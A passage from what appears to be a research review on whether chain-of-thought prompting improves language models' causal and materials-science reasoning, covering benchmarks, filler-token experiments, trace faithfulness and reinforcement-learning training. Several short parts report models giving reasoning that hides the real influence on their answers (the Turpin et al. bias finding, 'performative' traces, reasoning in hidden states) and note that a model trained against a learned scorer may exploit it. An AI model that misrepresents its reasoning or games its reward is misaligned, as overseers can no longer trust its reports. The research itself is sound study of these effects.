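The way Li and colleagues chose the questions also limits what the results show about scientific mechanisms. To prevent models from answering from memory, they kept a cause-effect pair only if three advanced models all identified no causal link between the two without the passage. A question about grain size and strength would probably be excluded, because models can already identify that link. METER therefore mostly measures how well a model uses an unfamiliar passage.

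#### What kinds of mistakes models made

Each wrong option in METER either contradicts the passage or the question, adds an unfounded statement, reverses cause and effect, or states an irrelevant fact. With zero-shot direct answers, irrelevant facts made up 46 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes on discovery but 16 percent on counterfactuals. The share of unfounded statements rose from 29 to 51 percent.

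Chain of thought seemed to change the kinds of mistakes more than the accuracy. On counterfactuals, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the share of the model's mistakes that were unfounded answers fell from 51 to 39 percent, and the share that were irrelevant answers rose from 16 to 34 percent. Adding examples without reasoning produced a similar shift, so the written steps may not have been the cause. Qwen3-4B's mistakes didn't shift in the same way.

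Li and colleagues argue that models rely too little on the passage at the higher levels. They blocked the answer options from receiving information directly from the relevant sentences in the first 24 layers of Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on discovery fell from 82.7 to 57.9 percent but barely changed at the other levels. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence, because information could have reached the options through the question, which comes between the passage and the options.

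In a simpler experiment, the researchers repeated the relevant sentences in the prompt for a sample of 500 passages to test whether pointing out the evidence helps. Qwen3-8B improved from 85.4 to 88.0 percent on discovery, from 63.7 to 65.9 on interventions and from 53.8 to 56.4 on counterfactuals. On the full set, zero-shot chain of thought had lowered its score by 3.6 points on discovery, hardly changed it on interventions, and raised it by 1.7 on counterfactuals. For this model, finding the right evidence may have mattered more than writing out steps. But people had marked the relevant sentences in advance, and ordinary prompts don't have such annotations to draw on.

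### Finding causal statements in medical and other texts

A simpler task is to decide whether a text states a causal link. Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, tested 13 open-weight models on this task with texts about medicine, finance, news and other subjects. "The fracture was caused by the fall" counts as causal. "The cause of the rash is unknown" doesn't, despite containing the word "cause". Reports of what people believe, such as what scientists think causes something, don't count either.

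The researchers compared zero-shot prompts with three-example prompts, and added reasoning to each. The table covers 729 single-sentence texts with explicit causal wording. The figures in brackets include only the texts for which the model gave a usable answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot direct | Zero-shot chain of thought | Three examples, direct | Three examples, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
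| Mistral 7B | 52.8 (53.0) | 60.4 (60.4) | 57.9 (59.9) | 63.0 (65.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 60.5 (64.0) | 65.2 (68.6) | 56.1 (63.3) | 50.3 (59.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.4 (57.4) | 59.3 (62.1) | 45.8 (55.9) | 48.1 (55.5) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 16.2 (57.0) | 54.0 (54.0) | 58.2 (58.3) | 45.4 (59.3) |

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 37.9 points higher with zero-shot chain of thought than with the direct prompt, seemingly because it gave more usable answers. It gave one for all 729 texts with chain of thought, but for only 207 with the direct prompt. On the texts it answered, its accuracy was 3 points lower with chain of thought, though this comparison is uncertain because the 207 texts may have been easier than the rest.

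Mistral 7B's gain of 7.5 points is better evidence, since the model gave an answer for nearly every text under both zero-shot prompts. The task involves no calculation, but the definition of a causal statement gives the model a short procedure: find the cause, find the effect, and check that the text presents the link as a fact. A single procedure also fitted every question in the sports task, where chain of thought helped PaLM.

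Mistral's gain didn't extend to texts without explicit causal wording, such as "Smoking damages the lungs." On 321 of these, it scored 74.8 percent with direct answers and 74.5 percent with zero-shot chain of thought. The reported recall figures imply that 99 of the 321 texts were causal, so always answering "no" would score 69 percent.

Mistral did best on the explicit texts when given three examples with reasoning, which Anuyah and colleagues describe as the most effective prompt for this task. But both DeepSeek models did better with zero-shot chain of thought. These reasoning models wrote at length even when told not to, and the researchers report that the models often ran out of tokens, so the DeepSeek results are weak evidence about the value of the examples.

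### Training models on causal steps

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, trained models to write causal steps, so their results don't measure the effect of a prompt. The results are still relevant to whether writing steps helps with a causal question that has a formal structure but no numbers.

CausalFlip contains pairs of similar yes-or-no questions about the same events, with opposite answers. In one pair, the questions are whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no) and whether the monsoon increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). One question from each pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set. A model that has only memorized which answer went with umbrellas and traffic will therefore get the test question wrong.

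There are three kinds of causal structure. With a confounder, one event causes the other two, as the monsoon does. In a chain, the first event causes the second, which causes the third. With a collider, two events independently cause the third. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B either on answers alone or on causal steps followed by answers. In a third method, they kept the steps in the training text but gradually stopped scoring the model on predicting them:

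| Accuracy on 1,000 questions (%) | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Trained on answers alone | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Trained on steps and answers | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Gradually less training on the steps | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Training on steps added 36.8 points for confounders, 5.1 for chains and 20.1 for colliders, compared with training on answers alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that the steps help the model base its judgement on causal structure.

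Part of the gain may simply come from facts about the causal graph stated in the steps, for example that no causal path leads from umbrella sales to traffic jams. Each test question has the same events as a training question, so training on the steps had already given the model much of the graph it needed. The answer-only model was trained on the same events without the graph. A test with entirely new events would show whether the model had learned how to reason about causes.

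The steps also made the model easier to distract. When the researchers inserted the same irrelevant text before the steps in every training sample, accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points with ordinary training on steps and 9.2 points with the gradual method. The inserted text did not change the causes, so the model trained the ordinary way had evidently learned something more fragile than a causal rule.

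### Explaining how a material forms

In materials science, a mechanistic question may be about why certain conditions produce a particular structure. *Mechanisms of Matter* (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2025) introduced MatterMech, a benchmark about making nanomaterials. It has 300 multiple-choice questions in each of eight areas, including ceramics, metals and polymers, and every question also has a fill-in-the-blank version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions from the abstracts of research papers, and a group of AI agents then revised them.

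The researchers compared "let's think step by step" with a prompt that lists what to consider: scientific accuracy, the principles of materials science, the relation between structure and properties, and the mechanism. The list doesn't contain the answer or name the relevant mechanism. Both prompts appear to be zero-shot.

| Model | "Think step by step" (%) | Principles (%) | Difference (points) | Change in tokens |
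|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-o1 | 56.31 | 60.51 | 4.2 | −20.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 51.47 | 54.61 | 3.1 | −13.2% |
| Qwen-Max | 60.99 | 61.82 | 0.8 | −8.3% |

All three models did better with the list of principles even though they wrote less, so longer reasoning does not explain the improvement. The list may have directed the models towards relevant knowledge, but even a broad list can do this only if the model already has that knowledge.

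Both prompts in the experiment ask for reasoning. Without a direct-answer condition, the experiment can't show whether either prompt is better or worse than asking for the answer directly, so it doesn't measure the gain from chain of thought. Qwen-Max's improvement is too small to be convincing. If the researchers used all 2,400 multiple-choice questions and the prompts produced different results on 20 percent of them, the 95 percent interval would extend about 1.8 points either way.

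Multiple-choice scores may also overstate how well models can explain a mechanism. In the main results, Marco-o1 chose the right option 60.5 percent of the time but filled in the missing term correctly only 21.1 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B scored 58.5 and 35.3 percent. Pu and colleagues accepted a term if a program rated its meaning as close enough to the reference, so they may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. Still, supplying one missing term is much easier than writing the whole explanation.

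### Calculating a material's properties

Materials science also has plenty of questions with exact answers. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MatSciBench*, collected 1,340 textbook problems whose answers are all numbers or formulas. One asks for the minimum yield strength of a steel spring, meaning the stress at which it starts to bend permanently. The spring has to absorb 2.07 megajoules of energy per cubic metre without permanent damage, and the steel's stiffness, E, is 207 gigapascals. The energy it can absorb per unit of volume is U = σ²/(2E), so

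σ = √(2UE) = √(2 × 2.07 × 207,000) = 926 megapascals.

The planning consists of recalling the formula and rearranging it, and the execution is a multiplication and a square root. The researchers compared three methods on the 1,025 problems without images:

| Accuracy (%) | Basic chain of thought | With self-correction | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.54 | 61.27 | 64.78 |
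| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.02 | 62.83 | 68.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.49 | 67.32 | 68.39 |
| Kimi K2 | 68.78 | 66.93 | 69.46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.41 | 67.71 | 70.15 |

Having the model write and run a Python program raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on average, compared with 22 points on GSM8K-Hard. The difference makes sense if the hard part of these problems comes before the calculation. Zhang and colleagues found that gaps in knowledge, misunderstandings of the problem and calculation mistakes were all common errors. Python reduced the calculation mistakes, but running a program doesn't supply missing knowledge, such as which formula applies to a spring.

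In questions with figures, a similar problem occurs earlier, when the model reads the figure. GPT-5 scored 75.0 percent on text-only problems and 53.0 percent on those with images. Across the seven models that took the image questions, 69 percent of classifiable errors came from misreading the figure. A model that misreads a temperature on a graph can get the wrong number even if the rest of its solution is correct.

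In self-correction, the model looks for problems in its first answer and then revises it. Across the five models, this turned 342 correct answers into wrong ones and 233 wrong answers into correct ones. In 70 percent of the harmful changes, the model had found a problem that didn't exist. Extra written reasoning can therefore lower accuracy even when the question has an exact answer, because checking a solution often takes the same knowledge as finding it.

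MatSciBench also has no direct-answer baseline, so it can't show whether basic chain of thought helps with these problems. It probably does, given the large gains on other mathematical questions, but the benchmark measures only the effect of more elaborate methods.

### Do gains return when a question becomes calculable?

If chain of thought helps mainly with calculation, rewriting a scientific question in a calculable form should restore the gain. The best evidence for this in this section is CausalCoT, which helped GPT-4 by turning each question into a formula. The small, inconsistent gains on METER, which requires no calculation, also fit the idea.

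But these results come from different models, prompts and questions. CausalCoT also gave GPT-4 a detailed procedure, whereas the METER prompt without examples only added "Let's think step by step". The improvement may have come from the procedure itself. The results for Mistral on explicit causal statements and for the list of principles on MatterMech suggest that guidance can raise accuracy without any calculation.

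Rewriting a question can also change what it tests. Consider a steel whose grains grow from 10 to 40 micrometres during heat treatment. The mechanistic question is why this weakens the steel. To make it calculable, someone could supply the Hall–Petch relation with σ₀ = 70 megapascals and k = 0.74 megapascals times the square root of a metre. The strength would then fall from

70 + 0.74/√0.00001 = 304 megapascals

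to

70 + 0.74/√0.00004 = 187 megapascals.

A model can do this calculation without being able to explain dislocations, or explain them correctly but get the square root wrong, so a gain on the calculation would not show that chain of thought improves the explanation.

A direct test would give the same models both versions of many such questions, with and without chain of thought. Both versions should use the same facts, and both should be multiple-choice so that scoring doesn't favour either. In a one-shot test, the example for the mechanistic version should cover a different mechanism from the question, and the calculable version would need its own matching example.

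The result of interest is the gain on calculable questions minus the gain on mechanistic ones. Subtracting two gains adds their random errors, so the test needs more questions than one that measures a single gain. If chain of thought changes whether the answer is correct on 20 percent of questions, and the results for the two versions are independent, the test needs about 1,250 questions in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the gains.

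## Why a long reasoning trace can leave accuracy unchanged

A model can write several hundred words about a mechanism and then choose the same option it would have chosen without them, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy also stays the same when reasoning traces across a set of questions spoil as many answers as they correct.

### Shallow traces

A reasoning trace is shallow if it restates the question, lists background facts or justifies an answer the model was already likely to give, without producing a result that later steps need. A long, technical trace can still be shallow. In the cafeteria problem, the step "23 − 20 = 3" is not shallow, because the next step needs the 3.

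Here is an invented trace for a multiple-choice version of the question about metal grains, in which the right option is that grain boundaries obstruct dislocations:

| Sentence in the invented trace | What it does |
|---|---|
| The question is why a metal usually becomes stronger when its grains become smaller. | Restatement |
| Grains are the small crystals that make up a metal. | Recall |
| A metal bends permanently when dislocations slide through its crystals. | Recall |
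| Grain boundaries obstruct dislocations, and smaller grains mean more boundaries, so the metal is harder to bend. | Inference |
| This agrees with the Hall–Petch relation, in which strength rises as grain size falls. | Check |

Whether a trace is shallow depends on the model as well as the text. A model that knows the textbook explanation could pick the right option immediately, so the whole trace is shallow for that model. The fourth sentence contains an inference, but it only produces the answer the model could already give. A model that knew the separate facts but had never connected them might need that sentence to answer correctly.

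The check at the end could hardly fail, because the Hall–Petch relation only confirms that small grains strengthen a metal, which was given in the question. The check would still have passed if the model had wrongly attributed the effect to impurities. Arithmetic often allows better checks. In the problem where Courtney overstated a crowd by 20 percent and reported 48 people, a model that wrongly answered 38.4 could add 20 percent, get 46.08 instead of 48, and notice the error.

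### Content or computation

Extra tokens might help for two main reasons. They add facts and intermediate results to the model's input, and every token, whatever it is, lets the model do more processing before it has to answer. Researchers can separate these explanations by replacing the trace with filler, such as a row of dots. The filler should help if the extra processing is enough on its own, but not if the model needs the content.

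Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, defends a third account, in which the model reasons mainly in its hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass between its layers) and the written text shows only part of that reasoning. If so, changing those states should change the answer even if the text stays the same. Wang considers this the best default assumption but accepts that many of the supporting experiments also changed the amount of computation.

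Early tests of filler supported the content account. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's traces with dots on eight multiple-choice tests and found no increase in accuracy on any.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use filler. They trained a small four-layer model on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list of digit strings and has to determine whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 contains such a triple because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first position and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second. On lists of 12 strings, the model scored 66 percent when it answered immediately, close to guessing, and 100 percent when it answered after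 a row of dots.

The dots help because the puzzle splits into parts that the model can work on in parallel. At each dot, the model can add one pair of strings, and a later layer can look for a third string that completes the triple. Dots can't replace a long series of dependent steps, because they feed no results back into the model.

The model also needed special training to use the dots. It learned to do so when half of its training sequences had written sums in the same parallel layout. When trained on dots alone, it did no better than without them, and when trained on solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones, it failed to learn in eight of nine runs. In most ordinary explanations, later steps also depend on earlier ones, so Pfau and colleagues didn't expect language models of the time to benefit from filler.

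Some larger models now do, without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with few-shot prompts whose five examples also contained filler. One question was "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" On questions like this, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to 72 percent. Results on three other tasks were:

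| Few-shot accuracy (%) | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 21.1 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet worked about equally well, but filler placed before the question didn't help. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

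Brauer and colleagues could also read intermediate values from the hidden states. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, the first appeared early in the filler and the second later. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were still there but their sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them. Copying the hidden states at the filler positions from one question to another made the first question's answer more likely. On these tasks, at least, a model can reason in its hidden states even when the text contains no reasoning.

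All of these tasks end in an exact operation on a fact or a number. The grain question mainly requires recalling the explanation, so these tasks give little reason to expect that dots would help with it. In the rule-induction tests, dummy text generally lowered accuracy.

### Making the worked examples longer

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, lengthened the reasoning in few-shot worked examples by adding steps such as rereading the question, explaining its words or checking the answer. One StrategyQA example asks whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. In the longer reasoning, comments on Tokyo, taxis and the museum come before the fact that there is sea between the city and the museum.

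With GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy generally rose as up to six reasoning steps were added to the examples. On StrategyQA, it rose from 65.3 percent to 68.9 percent with handwritten examples and to 70.3 percent with automatically generated ones. Length also seemed to help without examples. "Let's think step by step" scored 58.3 percent, about the same as direct answers, but adding "you must think more steps" raised the score to 72.6 percent.

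Jin and colleagues concluded that the length of the reasoning matters more than its accuracy, because arithmetic examples containing a mistake still worked. But the mistake they print is "10 + 8 = 48", and the next line gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48. The added steps also included equations and checks, so the longer prompts differed in content as well as length. The main results use whichever number of steps worked best on each dataset, which favours the longer prompts.

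### The same plan at two lengths

Models tend to write more when they are struggling, so simply comparing long traces with short ones can make the long ones look harmful. To avoid this, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, had 25 models answer each question many times. They then paired a shorter response with one that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. A language model judged whether the plans matched from text with the numbers hidden, and Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked many of the pairs. The prompts appear to have been zero-shot.

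| Accuracy of longer minus shorter responses on MATH-500 (points) | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | 1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | 3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models not trained to reason | 0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

*Brackets show 95 percent intervals.*

For the independently trained reasoning models, the difference was −0.5 percentage points. The interval is narrow enough to rule out any useful average benefit from extra length on this benchmark. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, benefited slightly. Some models also benefited on the easier problems of GSM8K, where longer responses from Mistral 7B were 7.9 percentage points more accurate.

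To find out what the extra text contributed, Wang and Reid had a language model label it without knowing which responses were correct. Checking was more common when the longer response in a pair won than when it lost, both for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models and for the independently trained ones. Elaboration and restatement did not distinguish the two cases. The labels describe finished responses, so they don't prove that the checks caused the wins. But unlike restating the question, a check that can fail, such as adding 20 percent back to 38.4, gives a model a chance to correct itself.

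#### Rewritten traces

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid used language models to rewrite traces from four models in two versions, one concise and one wordy, with the same steps. They hid the numbers and had the original model complete the answer. The wordy version scored higher in 25 of the 32 model-benchmark combinations, typically by 1 to 4 points.

The count of 25 is generous because Wang and Reid used two methods to check that the versions had the same content, and counted a combination if either method gave a positive result. With the language-model judge alone, 20 of the 32 combinations favoured the longer version. Many of the differences could be noise.

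Part of the benefit seems to come from how well the longer version explains the steps. When Wang and Reid replaced every number with a placeholder, the longer version's advantage roughly tripled on four arithmetic benchmarks. Without its numbers, a concise trace such as "6 + 8 = 14" contains almost no information, while a wordy one still describes someone buying toys and giving some away. The researchers treat this as a stress test because models don't normally read text with all the numbers missing.

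A separate experiment on GSM8K started from correct solutions. A trace of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over direct answers, depending on the model. Padding it to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Reasoning about as long as the padded trace gave higher accuracy than the padded trace for all six models, by 2 to 25 points. These results are compatible with the benefit from filler in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which are far larger and had filler without any written reasoning.

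#### Evidence outside mathematics

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematical or symbolic tasks. The comparison of responses with the same plan used only MATH-500 and GSM8K. The rewriting experiment included one commonsense benchmark, StrategyQA, where the longer version raised accuracy for two models (by 5.7 and 2.3 points) and lowered it for the other two (by 2.6 and 2.3). In the experiment based on correct solutions, the longest traces lowered StrategyQA accuracy by 4.4 points for Phi-3-mini and 3.6 for Yi-1.5-9B, although they raised both models' accuracy on GSM8K.

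In materials science, the only evidence is a comparison between models. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate models on their textbook problems often wrote much longer outputs. The models also differed in training, so the result doesn't show that a given model would do better by writing more.

### Does the answer depend on the trace?

When Wang and Reid put a false step into the StrategyQA traces, accuracy fell 9 to 34 points below that of direct answers. The models were evidently using the reasoning in the traces, even though making it longer didn't reliably improve accuracy.

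A model's own trace may matter less if the model has settled on an answer before it starts writing. The trace then justifies the answer after the fact, which Lanham and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models biased few-shot examples, such as ones where the correct option was always A. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, the models wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention the bias. A trace might likewise not reveal that the answer in a one-shot example had biased the model.

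#### Cutting a trace short

Researchers can test whether a trace influences the answer by stopping it partway and asking for the answer immediately. They might stop the invented trace about grains after the third sentence. If the model still chooses the right option, it didn't need the rest. They can also change a step, for example to say that grain boundaries help dislocations slide, and see whether the model changes its answer.

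Lanham and colleagues did both with zero-shot prompts. They cut each trace after every sentence, and in a separate test they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In the table, a score of 0 means that the answer never changed, and higher scores mean that it changed more often:

| Test | Direct answer (%) | Gain (points) | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
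| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88 | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

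On the three school science tests, the full trace changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time, compared with more than 60 percent on AQuA.

Accuracy rose by about one point on both ARC Easy and LogiQA, but for different reasons. On ARC Easy, the model was nearly always right already, and the trace hardly ever changed its answer. On LogiQA, the trace changed many answers, but it must have made almost as many wrong as it corrected, or replaced one wrong option with another. Shortening the traces would save tokens on ARC Easy with little loss of accuracy, while improving accuracy on LogiQA would require better reasoning.

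Even on a symbolic task, a model's answers can depend very little on its reasoning trace, so a test's subject doesn't fully determine whether the trace matters. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, replaced the numbers in GPT-3.5 Turbo's traces with random ones. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.2 to 1.8 percent, but accuracy on adding long numbers fell only from 78.2 to 76.4 percent. When they kept the original traces and added a suggested wrong answer to the prompt, accuracy on addition dropped to 22.8 percent and accuracy on GSM8K stayed the same.

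*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) tracked models' confidence in their answers as they reasoned through analytical and commonsense problems. Both instruction-tuned and reasoning models rarely changed their first answer, but when the reasoning models did, they were more likely to be correcting a mistake. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) similarly found that nine open-weight models often kept writing after the answer had formed in their hidden states. Both results fit the small gains on commonsense tests.

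#### What these tests can miss

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a step was useless. Another sentence may contain the same information, or the model may correct an inserted mistake. The model may also copy an answer stated in the last line, whatever the earlier steps contain. Wang and Reid cite work from 2026 that identified this problem in tests that corrupt traces.

A changed answer is ambiguous too, because altered text may confuse a model just by being unlike anything it would write. The choice of filler also matters. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single ellipsis because earlier researchers found that repeated filler gave less reliable measurements. Bao and colleagues mention doubts about Lanham and colleagues' measure, which can vary a lot after small changes to the test.

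The tests also don't show whether the reasoning is valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic mathematics problems whose traces had been swapped with those of unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid trace but still answered 82 percent of familiar problems correctly. The result shows that a model can answer correctly without writing a valid trace, though these models may still have reasoned in their hidden states.

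### Few steps change the outcome

A gentler test lets the model continue in its own words. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped traces after each step, had the model finish them 50 times, and measured how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change in that proportion:

importance of a step = share reaching the answer after it − share reaching the answer before it.

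In one geometry problem, a model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect on the outcome. The second led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point, and the share rose from about 52 to 94 percent, an importance of 42 points.

Steps that changed the share by more than 10 points were rare. They made up about 2 percent of the steps Qwen3-1.7B produced on mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off. Language models were also poor at identifying these steps from the text, especially in correct solutions.

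Du and colleagues ran one test outside mathematics, on 100 everyday moral disputes. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B wrote at least one important step in 58 percent of its responses. In the other 42 percent, no single step clearly changed the answer the model was heading toward. When the prompt suggested an answer, the share of responses with an important step fell to 15 percent.

These figures don't measure how many traces are shallow. Suppose a model always writes "23 − 20 = 3" when it reasons about the cafeteria problem, and then always answers correctly. The step has an importance of zero because the model was certain to write it, even though it might answer 27 without it. Stopping the trace before that step and demanding an immediate answer would show whether the model needs it. Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions, where a strong model can reach the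 right answer from any stage although every stage is logically necessary.

### Steps that make the answer worse

Some reasoning steps may lower accuracy as well as waste tokens. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 zero-shot traces per question from ten reasoning models, on competition mathematics and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They measured the share of each trace's steps in failed branches, which are approaches the model later abandoned. Among traces for the same question, those with a lower share were more often correct, for every model and in both subjects. This share predicted accuracy more consistently than trace length did.

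To test whether the failed branches caused the errors, Feng and colleagues took mathematics traces that had ended in a wrong answer, removed a failed branch, and let the model continue:

| Correct after continuing (%) | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
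| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing an abandoned branch from a trace raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The branch had remained in the model's input and apparently still affected what it wrote next. The effect may not be as large in traces generally, because the researchers edited only traces that had ended incorrectly, where branches are more likely to have been harmful than in traces that ended correctly.

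Signs of careful thought are also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) labelled 15,282 traces from 15 small models. Reasoning models expressed doubt several times as often as comparable models did, but among the language-only models, traces that expressed doubt were correct 13.9 points less often than those that did not. Traces in which a model corrected itself were correct 12.4 points more often. These are correlations, and a model may express doubt because a question is hard. On repeated attempts at the same mathematics questions, doubt was unrelated to a reasoning model's accuracy, while self-correction was still associated with more correct answers.

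*SCALAR* (2026), a materials science study with a one-shot condition, tested how well ten models predict a material's properties from a text file describing its crystal structure. With one or three examples in the prompt, chain of thought improved the models' explanations overall but often did not make their predictions more accurate or more consistent. With three examples, it did reduce prediction errors for all ten models, though several became much less consistent when the size of the structure changed.

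## Models trained to reason, on tasks without symbolic structure

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer, even without a chain-of-thought prompt. The question for one-shot prompting of these models is therefore whether a worked example adds anything to that reasoning.

### How training differs from prompting

Unlike prompting, training changes a model's parameters. Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and the training makes successful ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way.

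R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each training question, each with a reasoning trace followed by an answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the correct format. The researchers then compared each response with the other responses to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 responses solve the cafeteria problem and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

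R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its reasoning traces also became longer and contained more checking, although training never rewarded either.

The method needs answers that a program can verify. A program can check the final number in a mathematics problem or run code against test cases, but no program can reliably grade an explanation of why small grains strengthen a metal. A multiple-choice question on the same topic would be easy to grade, but a lucky guess would get the same score as sound reasoning. Developers can also train a second model to score open-ended responses, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. For this reason, DeepSeek used such scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training its R1 model.

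Guo and colleagues tested R1 at several points in its development. These are its scores before and after the stage of reinforcement learning that concentrated on reasoning:

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 15.0 |
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 74.1 | 83.8 | 9.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 66.1 | 70.7 | 4.6 |
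| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8 | 28.2 | 10.4 |
| CLUEWSC (what Chinese pronouns refer to) | 92.8 | 92.6 | −0.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 5.7 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 | −3.8 |

The largest improvement was in mathematics, and scores on the two tests of open-ended requests moved in opposite directions. The rise on SimpleQA doesn't fit a simple split between symbolic and other tasks, but some of it may be a recovery, because R1-Zero had already scored 30.3 and R1 started this stage much lower after training on a small set of example conversations.

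A prompt could in principle provide some of what training adds. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. When they made the untrained model start every response with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, it scored 13.2 percent, about a third of the way to the trained model's score.

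The rest depended on choices later in the response. In another test, the untrained model wrote the text, except that the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. The trained model supplied about 4 percent of the tokens, and accuracy reached 18.4 percent. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not have the same effect. A general instruction at the start of a prompt can't determine each of these choices, though Zhang and colleagues ran these tests only in mathematics.

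### Asking a reasoning model to think step by step

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on the 198 biology, physics and chemistry questions of GPQA Diamond. One zero-shot prompt asked for an answer "without any explanation or thinking", and another added "Think step by step." The researchers asked every question 25 times with each prompt, which let them measure consistency as well as average accuracy.

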